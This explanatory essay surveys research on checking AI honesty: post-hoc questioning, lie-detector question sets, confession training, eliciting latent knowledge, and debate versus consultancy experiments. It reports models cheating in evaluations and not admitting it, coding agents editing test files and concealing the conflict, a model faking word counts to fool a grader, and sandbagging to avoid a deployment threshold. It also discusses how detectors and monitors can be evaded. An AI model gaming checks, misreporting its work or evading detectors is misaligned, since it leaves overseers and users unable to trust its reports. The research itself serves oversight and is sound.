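Asking a model about its own conduct is harder. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes cybersecurity tests in which it looked for actions outside the rules, such as attacking a system that was not the target. Every model sometimes attempted such actions. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action accurately but said that the rules allowed it, which may have been a misunderstanding.

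A user might do better to ask "Which systems did you access?" than "Did you break any rules?" because the first question doesn't depend on how the model interprets the rules, and the user can check the reply against a log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the report of a successful task can still misdescribe what the agent saw or produced, so this check is needed even when the task succeeds.

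Users also cannot rely on a model to volunteer a problem it has noticed. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. In one, the program had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test expected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" to fail. An agent could pass every test only by editing the test file or writing code that broke the specification. Two Claude models never did either, while GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus did so in 65% to 86% of their attempts. Those three clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of these cases, although they had recognized it in their reasoning in 95%.

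When one extra sentence gave the specification priority over the tests, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts. Much of the cheating therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions. That does not excuse the reports, which often left out a conflict the models had noticed.

### Questions that have nothing to do with the answer

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a false answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying when asked "Did you just lie?", and it reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time when asked other follow-up questions about them. The researchers therefore switched to a fixed list of 48 yes-or-no questions that did not ask about the suspect answer.

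1. After the suspect answer, they ask one question from the list and record the reply.
2. They reset the conversation to the point just after the suspect answer and ask the next question, until they have all 48 replies.
3. A simple statistical classifier turns the pattern of replies into a probability that the answer was a lie.

Half of the questions concern lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten ask for plain facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no clear answer. One of these is a sentence in an invented language, and another asks for a random choice between yes and no. The questioner doesn't need to know anything about the subject of the suspect answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier on lies and truthful answers from GPT-3.5, then tested it in other settings without further training. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is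 no better than guessing.

| Where the lies came from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to lie, on new subjects | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one subject only | 0.98 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94–1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Nine versions of LLaMA trained to lie | 0.46–1.00 |
| Role play with a reason to lie | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer the user suggested | 0.42 |

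The role-play scenarios are closest to the owner's case. In one, a salesperson has to sell dogs of an unhealthy breed, and a buyer asks about their health. The classifier's score of 0.76 is well above chance but much lower than the near-perfect results for models told to lie about everything. For agreement with the user, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.74 when the classifier used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", which users can't see in an ordinary chat.

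The classifier seems to detect a tendency to keep lying more than it detects false statements. Its scores closely tracked how often the model lied in later answers. When Pacchiardi and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversations of truthful models, the classifier still gave a low probability of lying. It therefore can't detect honest mistakes. It can also miss a model that lies once and then tells the truth, and could easily miss an assistant that conceals one fee but is accurate about everything else. In the role-play scenarios, yes-or-no replies to the plain factual questions were almost useless (0.53), because lying about a dog while playing a salesperson doesn't affect the model's answer about Venezuela.

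Newer tests support this worry. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retested the method using the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Among 31 open models told to lie about trivia, it worked better on the more capable ones. They then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something specific. One version, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, but when the user asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

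Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. For the unrelated questions, the median fell from 0.85 on trivia lies by the original Qwen models to 0.50, no better than guessing, on the versions trained to hide something. The AUROC also fell, from 0.93 to 0.62, so a better threshold would not have fixed the method. It did about as badly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. The kind of lie therefore seems to matter more than how the model acquired it, perhaps because keeping one secret leaves other answers unchanged.

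Cooney and colleagues also asked the model "did you lie in the last message?", but they ignored the reply and read the model's internal activity as it answered. This method kept more of its accuracy, which fell from 0.81 to 0.65. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports less benefit from such a question. Adding a scripted exchange in which the model confirms that it answered truthfully made little difference overall when the detector's training data matched the task. On other data, it improved some results for Llama models and worsened the results for Qwen.

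None of this is practical for the owner. She could type in the 48 questions, but she couldn't interpret the replies without a classifier and examples of known lies from a similar system.

### Training a system to admit what it did

If models don't reliably admit to misconduct when asked, developers can try to train them to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model gives its main answer, the developer sends a message asking for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and get another for admitting it.

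In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required word count after each sentence, whether or not the sentence was that long, which could fool a grader that counted badly. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to train both the model's answers and its confessions. As the model learned to fool the grader with its answers, its confessions became more accurate.

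*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might happen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward on the main answer. If denying the cheating would also fool the confession grader half the time, an honest confession has the higher expected reward if that grader accepts it more than half the time. The grader should readily accept a confession to a crude trick, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

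By the same reasoning, training discourages honesty when the misconduct is subtle. Suppose the grader notices a misleading omission only 2% of the time but misunderstands an honest admission of it 10% of the time. A denial then earns the reward in 98% of cases and an admission in 90%, so training favours the denial. A selective summary of a contract is much closer to this case than a miscounted sentence.

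OpenAI reports that across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model had an average 4.4% probability of breaking an instruction and not confessing. Read literally, that is a share of all cases, including those where the model broke no instruction. If the model broke its instructions a quarter of the time, it would have failed to confess to about 18% of its violations. OpenAI says that nearly all the misses happened because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A confession therefore does little to expose a stable false belief. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept.

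Barak and colleagues found that, with a newer version of the training, the model more often said plainly that it had broken an instruction instead of saying it was unsure. An exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly and still not reveal what nobody thought to ask.

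The owner of the firm has two further problems. First, whoever runs the system requests the confession, and in her case that is the supplier. Second, the confession reports whether the assistant followed its instructions. If the supplier told the assistant to leave out the fee, then leaving it out counts as following instructions, unless the assistant's training also treats candour towards the user as an instruction.

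*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to admit mistakes on simple factual questions and then also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Its own method puts the honest behaviour in a separate component that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so making the component stricter cannot affect ordinary use. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a range of models that lie. Prompting the models to be honest and training them on general examples of honesty worked best.

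Developers could also use a lie detector to decide which answers to reward in training, but the model might learn to evade the detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this training reduced deception only when the detector caught a large share of lies, the training used answers collected in advance, and the model was kept close to its original behaviour. If these conditions aren't met, a model may pass the detector only because it has learned which lies the detector misses.

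### Answers that match what the user would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a theoretical problem that all of these methods share. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it is not. The model's predictions may depend on information about the tampering that never appears on screen. The problem is how to get the model to report this information.

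A common illustration is a vault with a diamond in it. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera. Developers want to add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator reports what the model's internal information implies about the diamond.
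- The human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera would conclude, and gives that answer.

A reporter trained to answer questions about what a system knows could be a direct translator, which reports what the system knows, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. The two agree whenever people are right, and people can only write the training answers for cases they understand. If a thief steals a diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the security camera, the direct translator would say that the diamond is gone and the human simulator would say that it is safe. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the worry that a search for any reporter that fits the training answers will produce the human simulator.

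A contract assistant trained on the approval of reviewers who never read the schedules could end up in the same position. It would answer correctly about payment and notice, which the owner can check, but tell her that leaving is free, as a reader of those clauses would expect. Its answers wouldn't contradict one another, because they would all describe the contract as she understands it. Asking whether it is being honest wouldn't help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines putting that question to a model that works out what the questioner is most likely to believe, and the model replies that yes, it is now completely honest. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training has rewarded convincing answers.

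The owner can still avoid the problem by checking the schedule. There may be no such record in the vault example, because the thief has tampered with the camera that would have provided it.

Giving the people who write the training answers more time, better tools or help from other AI systems reduces the number of undetected errors, but it does not guarantee that none remain. It rules out any reporter that simulates a less careful reader, while one that simulates a reader with all this help still passes and is wrong wherever that reader would be.

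Another proposal is based on how much the answers vary. If a person could never tell from the camera whether the diamond was real, a human simulator might give much the same answer every time, while a direct translator's answers would follow the facts. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* therefore considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or more sensitive to changes in the model's internal state. It also gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses that internal state like a random number to pick one of the stories that fit what the person sees. In the contract case, the reporter would say there was a fee about as often as a reader would expect, so its answers would vary as the test requires, but they would not depend on which contracts had one.

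Developers could also plant errors that an ordinary reviewer would miss, and reward the system for reporting them. A human simulator would fail these cases because the reviewer it imitates would see nothing wrong. The system may learn from this to report whatever it has information about, but it may instead learn to report only the kinds of error that developers plant. A capable system might also recognize the planted cases.

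A system rarely knows exactly what its questioner can check, so telling the truth is the safer policy. Secret random checks strengthen this incentive, but it is weak when the questioner has almost no chance of catching a deception, as may be the case with a subtle omission.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so the problem they describe is the lack of a guarantee, not a finding about existing systems. Language models also learn a great deal about honest and dishonest reporting before anyone trains them to answer questions, which may make direct translation easier to learn than the theory assumes. GPT-5.6 Sol did report the missing data when Rocchia asked directly, but a simulator of a careful reader would have given the same answer, because the log showed that the query never returned.

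## Human judges questioning one system or watching two debate

The owner can't ask about a schedule she doesn't know exists. A second assistant that had read the whole contract could bring it up unprompted if its task were to argue that leaving costs money. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. They reasoned that it would work as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have since tested debate with human judges, usually comparing it with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single system.

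### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, choosing between a right answer and a tempting wrong one. General knowledge was almost no help with the invented plots, and in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

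The experts were also people, most of them from New York University's debate team, and they had the full story. As usual, consultants defended a wrong answer half the time, and they had twice as much space per turn as each debater. The website highlighted any passage that an expert copied from the story, so the judge knew it was genuine. Under both protocols, the judge could write questions and comments between rounds and decided when to stop.

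Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which they questioned one expert. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.04). Judges did worse in consultancies even though these lasted longer, 4.0 rounds on average compared with 2.7, and showed them more of the story, 5.8% of the text compared with 3.5%. Consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

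Each judge also gave a probability, and the scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily. Judges questioning a human consultant scored worse on average than if they had answered 50% at the start and stopped. Most of the shortfall came from a small penalty for each extra round. Without that penalty, they would have scored about the same as by answering 50%, because their confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit of being right 74% of the time.

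When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate lost its advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges as a consultant. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could be sure of the answer once they caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, but always had some doubt about an honest consultant. Questioning did expose falsehoods here, but the model was from 2023 and nobody had trained it to deceive.

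The comparison between the protocols is imperfect because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. Six of the 19 participants also belonged to the research team.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story but a more persuasive AI expert. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model instance picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked the exact matches, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Both protocols had three rounds and the same total word limit.

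People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Consultancy helped even though the consultant defended a wrong answer in half the cases.

Khan and colleagues also compared two versions of debate, one in which the judge read a finished transcript and one in which the judge could question either debater after each round. Judges were equally accurate in both. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were least sure about. Perhaps the opposing debater, who had the full text, had already raised the objections that mattered.

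The comparison is less informative for consultancy because GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant in the transcripts that judges read. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between reading these transcripts and questioning the consultant live, so a person's own questions were apparently no better than a model's. The comparison doesn't show how judges would have done if nobody had questioned the consultant.

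### Why the judges' questions failed

Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, along with the relevant parts of the stories. A case could have several causes. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 14%, the judge accepted such a consultant's answer despite seeing no plausible evidence, and in 11% the judge misread the exchange or overlooked something in it.

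Most of these judges asked for evidence against the consultant's answer, so they were not simply gullible. The consultant replied with genuine quotations that seemed to support its answer and left out the ones that refuted it. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of their failed consultancies, although careful interrogation sometimes drew out the right passage.

The judge can't easily learn from the consultant's silence. In the example of the supplier and the exit fee, silence was a bad sign because the owner knew there was a page stating the fee. These judges knew that the consultant had the whole story, but not whether it contained a passage against the consultant's answer. Honest and dishonest consultants would both say there was no such passage. Verifying the quotations doesn't help either, because it exposes invented evidence but not omitted evidence.

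An opposing debater with access to the story can quote the passage the judge is missing, but only if it finds that passage. In 67% of the failed debates in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, and in 26% it did not respond properly to the other debater. Judges also made mistakes. In a quarter of the failed debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

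Khan and colleagues tested further variations with models as judges. More rounds of questioning made these judges more accurate in consultancies, apparently because they agreed with the consultant less often. However, they became harder to persuade whether the consultant was right or wrong, so they also rejected more right answers. Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. A user who relies on questioning one system might therefore do worse as systems become more persuasive.

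The experts' quotations were also more useful than their arguments. Model judges did worse when the experts could only argue, because an expert defending a wrong answer could make things up. The judges did best when the experts could only quote. If this holds for people, the owner should ask the assistant for the exact wording of every clause on leaving, and read that before any explanation. She would still need to search the contract for clauses the assistant had left out.

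### Judges who already have an opinion

People who question a chatbot often have an opinion to defend, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Even someone who rightly believes that masks help may misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

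GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and an assigned side in the consultancies, with reference sources to cite. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions under both protocols. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancy sessions.

The published breakdown makes it possible to work out what happened in the consultancies.

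| Consultant's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judges who ended on the consultant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed with the consultant | 135 | 121 (90%) |
| Right | Disagreed | 83 | 62 (75%) |
| Wrong | Agreed with the consultant | 90 | 73 (81%) |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 140 | 71 (51%) |

Results like these could come from confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine). Judges who began in agreement with the consultant rarely changed their minds, which fits confirmation bias. But judges who began in disagreement switched to the consultant's side in 133 of 223 sessions (60%), although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance.

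A consultant who was right won over 75% of the judges who disagreed with it, compared with 51% for one who was wrong, so the exchange contained some evidence and the judges responded to it. But most judges' first answers were right, which left wrong consultants with more people to win over. As a result, talking to a single consultant moved judges towards a wrong answer about as much as towards a right one. The share of judges on the consultant's side rose from 62% to 84% when it was right, and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong.

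Judges who were right but unsure were the easiest to mislead. Of those who first answered correctly with 40% confidence or less, 40.7% abandoned their answer after a consultancy and 11.8% after a debate. Even in the most confident group, 26.7% abandoned a right answer after a consultancy, twice the rate after a debate. The owner, who has two clauses and a vague doubt about the fee, is probably closer to the unsure group.

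Questioning also left people overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned one advocate scored worse than if they had always answered 50%.

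Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points among both judges with mainstream views and sceptics. Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptics, who also became slightly more accurate after consultancy, the gap was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance. Most participants judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less information than sessions with 896 different people would.

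### People who read a debate and people who asked questions

GPT-4o is now an old model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment from October 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.5 was both consultant and debater. The experiment collected 507 people's judgments on ten subjects in science and technology, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two specific statements, saw a debate or a consultancy, then chose again.

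One debate was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and lost interest. The debater with the right answer pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't yet work. No program verified either side's claims, so readers had to decide which account was more believable.

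People in the debate group read a finished transcript and asked no questions. The consultancy sessions ran on the same chat platform as the experiment's group discussions, which suggests that those participants typed their own questions and got replies. The two groups therefore differed both in whether they saw one side or two and in whether they asked questions.

| | Read a debate (92 people) | Questioned a consultant (80 people) |
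|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 19 people | 16 people |
| Gave up a right answer | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Judges who watched a debate and judges who questioned a single consultant corrected wrong answers at nearly the same rate, but giving up right answers was rare after a debate and common after a consultancy. Those who had questioned the consultant also gained the most confidence, 16 points on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy remained at about chance. For a user, confidence gained from such questioning may be more dangerous than the original doubt.

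The improvement after debate is uncertain. The debate group happened to begin below 50%, so it had more wrong answers to correct, and some of its rise may be a return to chance-level accuracy. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but with so few people, that gap could easily be luck. The researchers also wrote the statements, and no outside experts checked them. Even if the whole gain is real, people who read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time.

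The experiment is still relevant to follow-up questioning because the group that improved had asked no questions. Khan and colleagues likewise found that questions from the judge added nothing to a debate. Both results suggest that debate helps because an informed opponent answers the advocate, not because the judge takes part. They do not show that questioning a single system is useless. Testing that would require a comparison group that judged one advocate's argument with no questions from anyone, and none of these four experiments included one.

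Combining several people's judgments helped more than discussion did. The researchers put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed the debate in a chat room, accuracy stayed at about 62%. Khan and colleagues also pooled independent judgments and reached up to 98% accuracy in debates with six votes. If the owner can consult a colleague, the colleague should read the material and decide before they discuss it.

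### The same debates with models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* also gave the debates to eight AI models, which first answered the questions unaided.

| Judge | Right before | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
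| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Sonnet 4 did no better with a single advocate, dropping from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies. To explain these results, the researchers argue that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. These models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so a debate could add little and a well-argued falsehood could mislead them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the judges had no access to the story, model judges improved from 48% unaided to 76% after debates, but only to 54% after consultancies.

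The researchers also instructed Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false belief about the general subject. After consultancies, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false. Like the people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, it shifted towards the position of the consultant, who was right half the time. After debates, it shifted slightly further towards the belief it had been told to hold.

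Having the model judges discuss in panels did not solve the problem. In panels of Sonnet 4 copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion somewhat more often (25.8%) than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). The pattern was reversed in panels of different models, though for panels of three that difference could be due to chance. A user who lets several copies of one model confer may therefore mostly learn the majority's initial answer.

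Rahman and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o judges the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. When the debaters also had these details, the judges were correct in 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Here too, a model may have been able to answer correctly without the debate.

### An assigned advocate is not an ordinary assistant

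In all four experiments, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. Michael and colleagues justify this as a worst case of a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right whether or not it is. An even split also makes the comparison with debate fair, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant may well be right more than half the time.

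A low score in consultancy therefore measures how poorly people resist an advocate, not how poorly they do with an assistant that is usually right. Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. Judges accepted the consultant's position in 83.9% of sessions when it was right and 62.6% when it was wrong. If they treated an ordinary assistant in the same way, and it was right with probability p, their accuracy would be

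0.839p + 0.374(1 − p).

This comes to about 61% at p = 0.5, close to the published result, and about 75% at p = 0.8. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 answers, 800 of them right. The debate figures are based on the assumption that judges are right 70.1% of the time, whichever side the assistant's answer is on.

| How the judge decides | Wrong answers accepted (of 200) | Right answers refused (of 800) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | Accepted answers that are right |
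|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 200 | 0 | 800 | 80% |
| First opinion, before any exchange | 78 | 305 | 617 | 86% |
| After questioning one consultant | 125 | 128 | 747 | 84% |
| After a debate | 60 | 239 | 701 | 90% |

Questioning one system now looks much better, raising the number of correct decisions from 617 to 747. This is a larger gain than debate produces, and it comes mainly from judges moving towards an assistant that is usually right. They would have made even more correct decisions by accepting every answer the assistant gave. Questioning also makes a judge's acceptance a slightly less reliable sign that an answer is right. Answers that judges accept after questioning are right 84% of the time, compared with 86% for answers that matched their first opinion.

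People make fewer correct decisions with debate here because they reject more right answers, but they accept fewer than half as many wrong ones as they do with consultancy. That tradeoff could suit the owner, who would much rather reread a clause than pay an unexpected fee, but it would not suit someone settling a bet about a film.

The calculation assumes that an ordinary assistant's mistakes are as persuasive as a falsehood GPT-4o was instructed to defend. They could be less persuasive, since an assistant that wasn't told to defend an answer may concede when the user points to a problem. They could also be more persuasive, because they will tend to fall on difficult questions, where the user is least able to object. Open consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues tried with models as judges, does not need this assumption.

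The experiments may also overstate how well an ordinary user would resist being misled, because Michael and colleagues' judges knew that the consultant might be lying, and the owner has no such warning about her assistant. The judges said that wondering whether the consultant was lying or hiding something made consultancies harder to judge than debates.

Debate experiments have their own artificial conditions. The researchers made sure that one of two answers was right and assigned someone to defend it. In ordinary use, nobody knows the right alternative, and two assistants choosing their own answers may both say that leaving is free. Assigning the second one to argue for a fee would at least give it a reason to search the schedules, but the owner would have to think of that position first.

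### What this means for people using chatbots

An ordinary user who doubts an answer usually has no debate to watch and hasn't been told to be suspicious. Her simplest check is to ask the same chatbot again, which puts her in the position of the consultancy judges. Kim and colleagues found that an explanation can make users more willing to accept a wrong answer. Questioning also lowered the accuracy of Recchia and colleagues' participants by a few points, much as it does for the judges in the table.

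The owner could create an opponent by giving the contract to an AI assistant from another developer, telling it to argue that leaving costs money, and asking for quotations with page numbers. She could then search the file for each quotation, as Khan and colleagues' program did with the stories. She is better placed than their judges because she can also read the surrounding page.

Debating all 40 claims in her summary would take more than seven hours if each debate lasted about 11 minutes, as sessions did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, so she would have to choose the few that would harm her most if they were false. An assistant told to find a fee will also tend to produce something that looks like one, so a confident argument from the second assistant is no better evidence than a confident answer from the first. If the second assistant quotes the schedule on page eighty-four and she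 finds the words there, she no longer needs to judge its argument. If it finds nothing, it may have missed the schedule too.

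## Weaker models as judges

The owner has no time to judge a debate about every claim in the summary, so she might give that job to a cheaper AI model. It could question the assistant or read a debate, then tell her which claims to accept. Developers might use weaker models as judges for a similar reason: they can't pay people to check every answer a system gives during training. In both cases, the judge has to catch errors made by a more capable system.

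Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, whereas earlier work had mostly used a single reading task. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all now very old. In three tasks, the answer was in an article that the judge could not read. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the system, so the two could differ only in ability. The ninth task used questions with images.

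When the researchers assigned the sides, judges did better after debates than after consultancies on every task. This is a weak test of debate, because the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than alone. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, although judges that could read the article themselves did better still. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and had no clear benefit for Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. Results for newer judges are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude Sonnet 4.

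Kenton and colleagues also cut both protocols from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. In a consultancy, the judge can use the extra rounds to ask follow-up questions, but these do not seem to have helped.

### When the system chooses its own answer

The experiments with people left open whether an assistant's honest mistakes are easier or harder to catch than a falsehood it has to defend. Kenton and colleagues found that honest mistakes are harder for model judges to catch. To study open consultancy, they selected the consultancies in which the system was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges did about as well as in ordinary consultancy when that answer was right, but worse when it was wrong. They suggest that the system makes its own mistakes on harder questions, which are probably hard for the judge too.

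Judges were reportedly equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the judge's acceptance is no evidence to the owner that the answer is right.

In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other has to oppose it. Judges caught many more wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones. When the article was hidden, judges were right more often overall in open consultancy, because the system usually chose correctly and they usually agreed with it. The calculation for an ordinary assistant showed the same tradeoff for people judging claims about COVID-19.

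### A critic that is free to agree

An opponent who must always object will also attack correct answers. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement. In their version of debate, one copy of a strong model solves a problem, and a second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. Both copies then argue for their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the solver defends the same solution without a critic.

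The experiments used 976 programming problems, where a solution had to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and then produce exactly the right output grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so it had everything it needed to check the answer itself.

One of Elasky and colleagues' pairs of models shows how macro-F1 works in practice. Qwen3.5-122B wrote the programs and Qwen3.5-35B judged them. Scaled to 1,000 programs, about 737 were right and 263 wrong. After consultancy, the judge accepted 160 wrong programs and rejected 35 right ones, so it correctly rejected 103. The F1 score for the verdict "incorrect" is twice the number of correct rejections, divided by that same number plus all the mistakes:

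(2 × 103) / (2 × 103 + 160 + 35) ≈ 0.51.

After debate, the judge accepted only 87 wrong programs and rejected 34 right ones, which raised its F1 score for wrong programs to 0.74. Its F1 score for right programs rose only from 0.88 to 0.92, because it already recognized those well. Macro-F1, the average of the two, therefore rose from 0.70 to 0.83, in line with the published gain of 14 points.

Debate produced gains of this size for three of the five pairs and no detectable gain for the other two. The table's scores are macro-F1, calculated from the published error rates. The fourth column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

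| Solver and critic; judge | Judge's score from the solution alone | Critic's score | Judge did its own checking | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B; Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 99% → 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 88% → 91% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6; Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 100% → 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 82% → 31% | +1.4 |
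| Qwen3.5-35B; Qwen3-4B (programs) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 67% → 53% | −0.2 |

A weaker model can detect a stronger model's errors. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. After the debates, Flash rejected 35 of Pro's 45 wrong solutions and none of its 75 correct ones.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that the three successful pairs met and the other two did not. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough. In the smaller Qwen pair, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and in the gpt-oss pair it was worse.

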